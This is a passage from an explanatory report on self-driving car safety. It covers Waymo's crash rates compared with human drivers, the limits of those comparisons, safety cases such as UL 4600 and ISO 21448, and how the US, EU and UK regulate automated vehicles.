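Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and that Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that San Francisco's result may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. It also argues that the average human driver is far too low a standard. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so beating it doesn't show that a robotaxi drives as well as a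 careful person.

Waymo's own figures are newer and more favourable. Through June 2026, Waymo reports that its cars in five metropolitan areas had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human benchmarks, regardless of fault. It puts the 82% reduction at 841 crashes, which implies about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. The sample is much larger than the IIHS's, but Waymo chose the benchmarks and did the analysis.

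Both comparisons provide evidence about driving on real roads, which no proof can supply. But they cover the whole service, including its sensors, remote staff and choice of streets, so they don't show how much the planner contributed. They also can't rule out a rare fault like the one Cruise estimated would cause a serious collision once in 10 million to 100 million miles.

### Rules and safety cases in 2026

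Aviation regulators approve a common design, then check each manufacturer's equipment and its installation. Monitoring continues after the equipment enters service. Katz and colleagues explain that the equipment broadcasts a report whenever it issues a resolution advisory, and researchers collect these reports to look for problems.

Self-driving cars have no common planner, so each developer has to argue that its own is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. UL 4600, a voluntary US standard first published in 2020, describes what a safety case should cover but sets no maximum crash rate. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a sensor that fails to recognise a pedestrian. Waymo uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready, and describes its crash data as a retrospective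 check.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, and these reports supply much of the public data. According to Waymo (2025), an amendment to the order took effect after June 16, 2025, so analysts must account for the change when comparing crashes before and after that date. The IIHS wants better federal monitoring.

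The European Union requires vehicles to be approved before sale. Its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles include tests and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and they suggest a target of at most one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing from driving data alone that a vehicle meets this target would take 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times the distance Waymo had driven by mid-2026.

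Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to implement fully in 2027, holds self-driving cars to the safety standard of careful and competent human drivers. Crash statistics don't record which drivers were careful, so regulators will need another way to measure how safe such drivers are.
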